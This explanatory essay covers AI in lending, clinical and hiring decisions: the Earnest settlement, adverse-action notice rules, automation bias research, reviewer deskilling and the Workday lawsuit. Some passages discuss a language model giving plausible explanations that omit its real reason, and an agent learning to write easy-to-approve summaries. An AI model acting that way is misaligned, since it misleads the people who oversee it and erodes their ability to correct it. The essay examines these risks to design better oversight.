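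Earnest's underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. The company also had no set way of recording overrides. An underwriter could offer someone at a top law firm a lower rate than the score indicated, on the theory that certain jobs lead to high incomes. Adjusting a single factor could change whether an application was approved or refused. The state alleged that some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes, and that staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

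Overrides like these can be unfair even when each one looks sensible. Suppose 200 applicants with similar finances score just below the minimum, and half of them work for employers that the underwriters recognise. The model refuses all 200. The underwriters then approve 20 applicants with familiar employers and five of the others. If all 25 repay their loans, a manager who checks the overrides one at a time will find nothing wrong. But applicants with familiar employers were four times as likely to get a loan. To notice this, the manager would also have to look at the 175 refusals that nobody overrode.

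Removing the underwriters wouldn't have made Earnest's lending fair. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a given college default. The state alleged that this was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents, without assessing whether they could repay. An underwriter who approved a well-paid graduate of a college with a high default rate would have been correcting the model. The settlement gives no figure for how often this happened, and it would be hard to find out without records of the overrides.

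The underwriters' decisions may also have affected later applicants. The state alleged that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least partly, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A habit that had influenced some of the underwriters' decisions could then influence all of the model's decisions. The LendingClub experiment has a similar weakness because it judged models by whether they matched the lender's past decisions.

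The settlement lets Earnest keep using overrides, but Earnest must train its underwriters in anti-discrimination law, review their decisions every year, and introduce controls to stop overrides from breaking that law. It must also document every such decision and keep the record for at least four years. These requirements would let someone make the comparison in the example above.

Earnest must test its models for unfair lending every year, and it may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate, a college's rank or the green card rule. It must also appoint a chairperson responsible for a team that oversees its algorithms, and a steward for the rules that reject applicants automatically. These appointments are close to Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands. The refused applicants may get nothing, however, because the $2.5 million goes to the state, and the attorney general can choose whether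 to pass any of it to consumers.

### The American duty to give reasons

Some of the allegations against Earnest concerned the letters it sent to people it had refused loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The CFPB's official commentary says a lender must disclose the principal reasons, but doesn't specify how many.

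*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the limits of the duty to give reasons. A lender can't just say that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

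In the first section's example, the agent's note to the loan officer read "recent default, score below minimum". In a letter to the applicant, "recent default" would probably be an adequate reason, but "score below minimum" would not. The default is also the reason that could help her, because she knows she has never defaulted.

The American duty requires less explanation than the CJEU does, but it also covers refusals by people, so it avoids the argument over whether a machine or a person really made the decision. Earnest's problems with refusal letters began with its human staff, who picked up to three reasons from a drop-down menu when they refused an application. The state alleged that various versions of the menu left out some educational factors, such as college rank, even though the models used them. If the real reason was missing, an employee chose another one. An applicant whose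 college had lowered her score might therefore have tried to fix something that had made no difference.

The settlement requires Earnest to use methods that ensure its credit models are interpretable, meaning that people can work out how the models reach a result. Earnest must also be able to check that each reason in every refusal letter is accurate.

Federal policy changed in 2025 and 2026, but the statute and regulation still require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a large batch of guidance. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes a 2022 circular about refusal notices when lenders use complex algorithms. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists a 2023 circular on the proper use of the agency's sample refusal forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawal of Guidance Documents*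 (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the agency won't rely on the guidance while it reviews it. Lenders have therefore lost official advice on how to apply the requirement to complicated models.

A larger change took effect on 21 July 2026, when the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended the rules on disparate impact, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that the agency will no longer use disparate impact to identify discrimination under ECOA. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May to challenge the rule.

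This affects how a state could bring another case like Earnest. Massachusetts alleged that using the Cohort Default Rate violated ECOA and was also discriminatory and unfair under state consumer law. The new rule weakens the ECOA claim but not necessarily the state-law claim. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes the agency's view that the rule doesn't change state laws on disparate impact. The allegations about inaccurate refusal letters didn't depend on disparate impact.

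### When an agent gathers its own evidence

A lender that uses a simple scorecard can calculate its reasons for refusing a loan. It scores every applicant on the same factors, so it can see which ones lost an applicant the most points. The van buyer lost 90 points for the default. If she complains two years later and the bank has kept the scorecard and her data, it can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

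An AI agent can choose what evidence to collect. It might ask one loan applicant for three months of bank statements and another for a letter from her employer, then refuse the first because of something in the statements. The second applicant's statements might have looked just as bad, but the agent didn't ask for them. A list of the evidence against the first applicant wouldn't show this difference in treatment.

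Early evidence can also influence the decision without appearing in the stated reason. Suppose the agent sees the stranger's default and asks the van buyer for a year of bank statements instead of the usual three months. It finds irregular cash deposits and refuses her because it can't verify her income. That reason is specific, and the documents support it. But the agent saw those deposits only because the default prompted it to look, and the refusal letter doesn't mention the default. She might spend weeks collecting proof of her income while the error stays in her file.

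The bank can't simply ask the agent what happened. A language model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out whatever tipped the decision. A better check would be to run the application again without the default. Because the agent may ask different questions each time, the bank would need to do this repeatedly. If the agent refused her in 18 of 20 runs with the default and three of 20 without it, the default would belong among the principal reasons, whatever the letter said. (These figures are invented.)

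Even this check has gaps. To rerun the agent, the bank needs the same version and everything the agent read the first time, including web pages that may since have changed. Without the default, the agent might also ask for a document that the bank never collected. The Earnest settlement requires the company to keep the inputs for each application, the model's prediction, and a record of how it used that prediction. For an agent, the inputs would have to include every document it fetched, every question it asked and every search that found nothing.

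A bank could make the reasons for a refusal easier to find by dividing the work. The agent would collect documents and fill in a fixed set of fields, such as monthly income and years at the current address, and a scorecard would decide from those fields. The bank could then calculate its reasons as before. If the agent misread a payslip, "insufficient income" would correctly explain the scorecard's decision even though the applicant earned enough, but she knows her own income and could object. The scorecard would ignore anything without a field, such as a letter explaining why a fishing crew's pay varies with the catch. The agent could escalate those applications to a loan officer.

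The agent should also escalate any refusal for which it can't produce a specific reason that the evidence supports. Earnest had a version of this safeguard. One of its models generated reasons for refusal letters, and when it couldn't find a specific one, the application went to an employee. But according to the state, the employee had to work out why the model had already refused the applicant, without any insight into how it had reached that decision. An officer who receives such a case before the refusal goes out, with the documents and time to read them, can reassess the application and either approve the loan or give his own reasons for refusing it.

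## Whether people correct an AI's bad recommendation

A loan officer who reviews an AI agent's refusals can accept a bad recommendation, as people with automation bias do, or reject a good one because he trusts his own judgement more, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Experiments have found both tendencies. A bank that warns its officers against one may push them towards the other, so it needs to know which to expect.

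### 1,411 professionals and two AI systems

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight stops an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points, and decided how much to pay back.

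The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. They could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, which was based on a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had completed, or how much that applicant had repaid.

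About a third of the professionals chose without AI. The others saw grades from one of two models trained on the applicants' results. The "generic" model used all six characteristics, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

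Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic one, and afterwards rated the two as equally fair.

Ignoring the advice cost them money. In the table, the banking figures are the average points repaid on a loan of 100, and the hiring figures are the average number of correct sums.

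| Task and model | People's choices without AI | People's choices with AI | The AI's own picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, generic | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Banking, fair | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals picked applicants no better than chance, and the advice didn't improve their results. The models' advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same applicants.

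The generic model made the most profitable picks, partly because gender and nationality helped predict the results in this sample. EU law bars employers and banks from using that advantage. But the fair model's picks were also more profitable than the professionals' unaided choices, so a bank could have avoided this source of discrimination and still made more money.

### How ignored advice still changed the outcome

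Without AI, the professionals tended to prefer women to men and Germans to Italians. The fair model removed the preference for women. It did not change German participants' preference for German applicants, although the model ignored nationality. The generic model increased the bias against Italians.

The conference paper and the report's summary both say that the generic model turned a bias against men into a bias against women. But the report's detailed results describe less gender discrimination overall, with a clear reversal only among male participants.

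Advice that people mostly ignored could have such effects because the original biases were also small. As an invented example, suppose participants see 100 pairs, each made up of a man and a woman, and choose the woman in 52. If the AI's grades change only four of those choices, the women's total falls to 48, and a slight preference for women becomes a slight preference for men. A bank that found its officers rejecting nearly half of an agent's recommendations might wrongly conclude that the agent had little influence.

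Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They add that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker, because people's stated preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair model, the generic model or no model. The fair model didn't reduce the influence of those preferences, but participants don't seem to have relied on them more when they had advice to reject.

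Unlike real lenders and recruiters, participants in the experiment couldn't phone an applicant or ask for a document, and they never learned whether a choice had turned out well. Some said in later workshops that they would have come to trust the AI if it had proved right. Rejecting a recommendation also took one click, the same as accepting it. An officer supervising an agent that sends its own refusals accepts one by doing nothing and has to do extra work to reject it. Officers in that position may well accept more than 55%.

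### Doctors who followed planted errors

Medical experiments have found much more deference. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half had access to correct suggestions, and the other half to suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

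The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the graders didn't know which group a doctor belonged to. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports that doctors averaged 84.9% with correct advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, which contained errors in three of the six cases. If scores on the other three cases were unaffected, doctors scored about 23 points lower, on average, on the three flawed ones.

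Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the gap between them shows the effect of getting bad advice rather than good. It doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without AI. Errors in half the cases are also far more than most hospitals would tolerate. A trial with that many errors can fairly test whether doctors notice them, but it isn't a good way to estimate how much harm ChatGPT does in practice.

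Experience helps people correct an AI's bad recommendations, but even very experienced people miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

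The radiologists may have deferred partly because they had seen the system succeed on the first ten mammograms. The JRC's recruiters and bankers, who didn't defer, had only a grade from a model they had no reason to trust. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, a bank can expect automation bias to grow as its agent proves reliable, because each correct decision gives the officer another reason not to check the next one.

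Reviewers may not notice when an AI's bad recommendation has swayed them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians with AI support diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They felt somewhat more confident with the AI's support whether or not it was correct, though the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Similarly, the JRC's participants who said they had relied on the AI had followed it no more than the others. A deployer therefore learns little by asking its reviewers whether they judge cases independently.

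### Advice in ordinary use

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs round-the-clock clinics in Nairobi. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda's first tool for advising clinicians used decision trees to display reminders about some common conditions, but it didn't work well enough for the variety of patients. Penda then introduced AI Consult, which used a language model. In the first version, clinicians asked for feedback on the current visit and decided what to do with it.

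Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found some improvements in care after clinicians received feedback, which persuaded its quality team to develop the tool further. This is modest evidence because Penda was checking its own product. By the rule of three, even if the audit had found no harm, 100 cases couldn't rule out harm in 3% of visits.

An AI tool that gives advice only on request leaves the clinician in charge, but it misses the clinicians who most need correcting, because those who are sure of a wrong diagnosis have no reason to ask. A tool that interrupts could catch their mistakes, but it would also raise false alarms for clinicians whose diagnoses were right.

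*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which some doctors received assessments from a chatbot called PreA. The researchers checked whether these doctors had copied the assessments into their notes. A program did little better than guessing at distinguishing their notes from those of doctors without PreA, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly.

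So doctors don't inevitably copy an AI's assessment wholesale. But the comparison of notes didn't test PreA assessments with planted errors, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a bad one. The notes would also look alike if PreA's assessments had mostly matched what the doctors would have concluded anyway.

A study by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, had a more encouraging result than the JRC's. It compared lists of job candidates produced by recruiters, by AI and by the two together. The recruiters' lists were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and the combined lists were the fairest. It helped when recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves, whereas the JRC's participants could only choose between the two people on the screen. Reviewers may do more good when they can add to what an AI system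 found than when they can only accept or reject it.

### Who is right when they disagree

How much weight an officer should give to an agent's recommendation depends on how often each of them is right, and on whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose the agent is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and the officer in 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The agent alone is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the officer alone in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The agent is therefore right in

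0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%

of their disagreements.

The bank would get 80% of cases right if the officer always insisted on his own answer and 90% if he always deferred to the agent. Either way, it would gain nothing from having both. The officer improves on the agent only if he can identify, among every 26 disagreements, a group in which he is right more often than not. The nurses who often overrode their triage tool, and did worse than the tool alone, may have lacked this skill.

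The average of 69% can hide a large difference between the two directions of disagreement. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients have a true emergency, and the agent is 90% accurate and the nurse 80% accurate, both on emergencies and on other patients. In 1,780 cases the agent recommends waiting and the nurse disagrees, but she is right in only 16 of them. In another 820 cases the agent flags an emergency and the nurse disagrees, and she is right in 784. Emergencies are rare, so the judgment that a patient can wait is usually right.

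The harm from each kind of mistake also matters. Acting on the nurse's 1,780 alarms would mean about 111 assessments for each emergency caught, which could still be worthwhile if the patient might otherwise die. Overruling the agent's 820 alarms would send home 36 patients with real emergencies, even though the nurse is right in 96% of those cases. A deployer should record the outcomes of the two kinds of disagreement separately before telling staff whether to trust the nurse or the agent.

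Information that only the loan officer has can reverse this result. Suppose he notices that the addresses in the van buyer's file don't match, and phones her. The agent is right on 90% of all applications, but it may be right on only 40% of those where the addresses don't match. If the officer is right on 95% of such cases after a phone call, the agent alone is right in 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of them and the officer alone in 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. The agent is then right in only about 3% of their disagreements. An officer who can name a relevant fact that the agent didn't have should usually trust his own judgment, whatever the agent's overall record.

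If the officer and the agent rely on the same faulty credit file, they will often be wrong together. The table varies how often both are wrong while keeping their accuracy at 80% and 90%.

| Cases where both are wrong | Disagreements per 100 cases | Agent right when they disagree | Agent's errors the officer could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 26 | 69% | 8 of 10 |
| 5% | 20 | 75% | 5 of 10 |
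| 8% | 14 | 86% | 2 of 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 100% | none |

In the bottom row the officer is still right 80% of the time, but he is useless as a check on this agent. His agreement is also weaker evidence that a decision is right. If their errors are independent, 97% of the decisions they agree on are right. If both are wrong in 8% of cases, that falls to 91%, which is barely better than the agent alone.

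Automation bias leads reviewers to make the same errors as the AI agent, because a reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may adopt it. In Dratsch's study, radiologists became much more likely to be wrong on the mammograms where the AI was wrong. If a hospital or bank measures its reviewers' accuracy without the AI and assumes their errors are independent of the AI's, it will overestimate how many of the AI's errors they will catch when working with it.

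### What the reviewer gains by objecting

A bank officer may sign off on an AI's recommendation to refuse an applicant even when he suspects it is wrong. Suppose he has 48 seconds for each decision and thinks there is a 30% chance that one refusal is a mistake. If a wrong refusal costs the bank and the applicant $2,000 together, a $50 check would save $600 on average. But the check takes ten minutes, in which he could decide about a dozen other cases, so it counts against him if his manager judges him by the length of his queue.

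As with the triage nurses, what gets recorded discourages the loan officer from objecting to the agent's advice. If he approves a loan against that advice and the borrower defaults, the bank can see who approved it. But if he follows the agent's advice and rejects someone who would have repaid, there is no default to trace back to him.

Gaudeul and colleagues at the JRC interviewed 13 of their participants about how they make such decisions at work. Most didn't question their employers' priorities, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Several wanted clearer instructions about when to override an AI system. According to the JRC's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals often put company interests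 before fairness.

That finding comes from a few volunteers talking about their jobs. The experiment involved no real employer, so company loyalty may not explain the choices of all 1,411 participants. Still, the finding suggests that human oversight may protect applicants only to a limited extent. A reviewer who sees himself as the bank's representative may correct the agent when its mistakes lose the bank money, but not when they hurt only the people it refuses.

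### Reviewers who lose the skill to object

Even a reviewer with time and good incentives may become worse at the job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the machine's rare failures.

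Agents make it even harder for people to correct bad recommendations, according to Mitchell and colleagues. They produce plans, explanations and records of their actions faster than a person can read them, and they tire people with requests for approval. Programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. New staff may never learn to do the work themselves, and so may never gain the knowledge needed to judge it.

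If a developer treats tired reviewers' approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. Reviewers then look even less closely, and their approvals become a worse guide to quality. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as possible and don't claim to have observed all of it.

The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Its evidence includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether a loan officer gets worse at spotting a wrong refusal. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Its answer is that someone using a search engine judges a result, whereas someone supervising an agent has to follow a plan while the agent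 carries it out. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't prove that people will fail to adapt.

Lost skill could be hard to reverse. Suppose the officer's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% while the agent's stays at 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the agent is now right 79% of the time instead of 69%. The officer therefore has more reason to defer, and if he does, he gets less practice.

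A bank also cannot detect the problem by counting overrides. An officer who has lost skill but still makes his own judgments disagrees with the agent in 34 cases out of 100 instead of 26. An officer who has stopped reading disagrees in almost none, but the bank would see the same pattern if the agent had stopped making mistakes.

### Remedies, tested and proposed

Researchers have tested a few remedies. The JRC's fair model removed a gender bias but not one based on nationality. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors were still susceptible to bad advice after training. The training may have helped, but the trial couldn't show whether it did because it had no untrained group for comparison.

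The form of an explanation also affects whether people follow an AI's wrong advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which radiologists saw a language model's diagnosis with different kinds of explanation. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most, perhaps because they could check the steps against the image. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

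Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave some of its 72 physicians, all trained in AI, a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal can direct attention to the right cases only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage test were highly confident about every emergency they missed, so a confidence signal would not have flagged those cases.

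Mitchell and colleagues list many more measures, which they draw largely from research on other kinds of automation. Several would suit the bank:

- The officer records his own decision before he sees the agent's. This keeps their errors more independent, but it conflicts with the Copenhagen result, where recruiters did better by starting from the AI's suggestions. The order may matter less when reviewers can go on to search for themselves.
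- The person who reviews decisions doesn't benefit from approving them, and has no target for the number he clears.
- Software tracks whether he spends less time on each case while approving just as many, or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. The second of these checks is the authors' own proposal.
- The bank plants known errors among the cases to see whether he catches them.

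The paper leaves the evaluation of these measures for AI agents to future research. It warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people try to improve their scores on it. It also cites early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

The bank could measure the figure it needs, in the last column of the table of shared errors, most directly by planting errors. But it would need to plant many. If the officer catches 8 out of 20, his true catch rate could plausibly be 19–64%. If he catches 80 out of 200, the range narrows to 33–47%. The planted errors must also resemble the agent's real mistakes, because an officer who spots every misplaced decimal point may still miss a default recorded against the wrong person.

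Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers regularly do the work themselves without AI. The loan officer would need one working day a week to decide 24 applications at 20 minutes each. If the agent decided the same applications separately, the bank could compare the two sets of decisions, investigate the disagreements, and estimate how often the officer is right when the agent is wrong.

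## Hiring and dismissal by algorithm

Someone who loses a job, or never gets an interview, sees only the result, so courts and legislatures have had to work out who made the decision. A lawsuit in California concerns whether a company that sells hiring software shares responsibility with the employers that use it. In Amsterdam, drivers persuaded a court that the staff who supposedly reviewed their dismissals had contributed almost nothing. In September 2026, California's governor signed a law on how far employers may rely on software to dismiss people.

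### A software vendor as the employer's agent

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) describes him as a Black, disabled man in his 40s. He claims Workday's system for recommending applicants discriminates by race, age and disability. JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism* lists the federal laws he relies on: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), which protects people aged 40 and over.

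Much of the case rests on disparate impact, so Mobley doesn't have to prove that anyone at Workday meant to exclude him. A practice that affects age groups differently can still be lawful if there is a good enough justification for it.

Workday first argued that it wasn't the employer and didn't make the hiring decisions. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, had said much the same about its scores. The court dismissed Mobley's original complaint but let him file an amended one (Holland & Knight, 2025). Mobley argues that Workday acted as the employers' agent. He doesn't allege that it was, or might have become, his employer (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

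In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf and with the other's authority. The alleged agent here is Workday the company, not its software, and Workday could be an agent even if the software only added up points. Federal anti-discrimination laws treat an employer's agent as an employer, so a company that takes over part of the hiring can be liable alongside its customer.

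A recruitment firm that reads applications for a bank and discards most of them is fairly clearly the bank's agent. A company that sells the bank a spreadsheet isn't, because the bank's staff still choose whom to hire. Whether Workday is an agent depends on what its tools do. According to *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, they can automatically reject applicants or move them forward. If so, employers have delegated to Workday some of the work a recruitment firm would do.

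In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would amount to a violation, so she didn't find that Workday had discriminated, or even that it was in fact an agent.

### From one applicant to millions

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join by opting in. Workday objected that it doesn't reject applicants. According to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's), she answered that Mobley alleges otherwise, and that a low score might count as a recommendation not to hire anyway. Workday also warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. She replied that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason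 not to tell applicants about the case.

The judge saw the central question as whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports her view that the same evidence could answer it for all the applicants, however much weight each employer gave to the recommendations. Under the SCHUFA ruling, by contrast, a score counted as a decision only if lenders drew strongly on it. Her approval was preliminary, and Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations are too different for a single case.

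In January 2026 Workday raised a more basic objection, that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had already taken that view. The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an advocacy group for older Americans, asked to file a brief opposing Workday, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). Judge Lin sided with the applicants.

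In June she also let the plaintiffs pursue claims nationwide under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters (Miller, 2026, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*). By early July she had refused to let Workday appeal the ADEA question immediately, according to Law360's case log, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still raise that question after a final judgment, and the two contrary appeals rulings give it a serious argument.

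None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools put older applicants at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs will need to compare people who applied for similar jobs at the same employer, because a count of rejections across all of Workday's customers could show a gap even if no employer treated older applicants differently. Suppose one popular employer advances 10% of applicants of every age, and a less popular one advances 50%. If 800 of 1,000 older applicants choose the popular employer and 800 of 1,000 younger ones choose the other, 18% of the older applicants advance and 42% of the younger ones do.

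Private lawsuits of this kind became more important in April 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these statutes, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

Holding a vendor responsible also has practical advantages. An employer with 200 applicants in each age group can't tell whether a gap between 10% and 8% is due to chance. A vendor that sees 20,000 in each group can tell easily, and it can correct the tool for every customer at once.

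A shared tool may also do more harm than one biased recruiter. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of an interview at each of ten employers. If their recruiters judge her independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If all ten follow a single score that passes or fails her everywhere, that chance is 90%. Employers can set up the same software differently, so the real figure may fall between the two. None of the ten would see from its own records that the others had rejected her too.

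Holding vendors liable could let employers off too lightly in practice. Employers choose the tool, decide which applicants it may reject without human review, and can override it. They keep their own legal duties even if the vendor, Workday, is treated as their agent, but when a case names only the vendor, nobody at the employer has to explain those choices.

### An AI interviewer that leaves the decision to a recruiter

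Applicants who pass the first screening may now be interviewed by an AI agent. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a field experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other businesses. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, reports that 67,056 of these were eligible for random assignment to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two.

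The AI interviewer, called Anna, told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the human recruiters, asking about eligibility, experience and career goals, and could adapt its follow-up questions to the answers. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test result and decided whether to offer the job, and applicants knew this in advance.

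Of the applicants assigned to the AI agent, 9.73% received an offer, against 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in one for at least a month. PSG's recruiters had predicted that the agent would do worse than they did. They don't seem to have lowered their standards, since retention rose by at least as much as offers. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired were no less productive.

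AI-interviewed applicants may have received more offers because, according to the transcripts, the AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' and covered more topics on average. The share that counted as comprehensive was only slightly higher, at 42% against 39%. Technical faults affected 7% of the AI interviews, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they didn't want to speak to an AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own.

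The recruiters may also have judged the two kinds of interview differently, since they had conducted every human-led interview they reviewed but had taken no part in the AI-led ones. They gave applicants interviewed by the AI higher interview scores but relied less on those scores and more on the language test. Some of the gain could therefore come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a company could do without AI. To measure that, the experiment would have needed another group of applicants, with one recruiter conducting the interview and a second reviewing it.

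Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG in August 2025, after the study ended. The company supplied the data but had no part in the analysis, and the researchers registered their plans beforehand.

### What higher offer rates say about fairness

Among applicants who answered a survey, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. The difference is encouraging, but the survey measured only what applicants noticed. An applicant might sense a recruiter's hostility but not know that software misheard her or that a reviewer later marked her down.

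The 12% increase is also an average, which can rise while some applicants do worse. Anna converts speech to text before it responds. Suppose it often mistranscribes what one applicant in ten says, perhaps because of a stammer or an unusual accent. If the offer rate fell from 8.70% to 5.50% for those applicants and rose to 10.20% for everyone else, the overall rate would still be 9.73%. This example is invented, but a company that looked only at the overall rate couldn't rule out something like it. The company would have to compare offer rates for each group and check a sample of transcripts against the recordings.

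Even equal offer rates wouldn't prove that the recruiters chose the right people. The firm could see whether the people it hired stayed, but not how the roughly 90% who received no offer would have performed. The jobs were also in customer service, where speaking clearly is part of the work. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns that AI interviews can reward a communication style unrelated to the job, which is a bigger danger in hiring for a warehouse or laboratory.

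Leaving the decision to a recruiter doesn't guarantee fairness either. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment on recorded interviews, found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that it didn't find in the AI's. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals' own preferences also influenced their choices between applicants.

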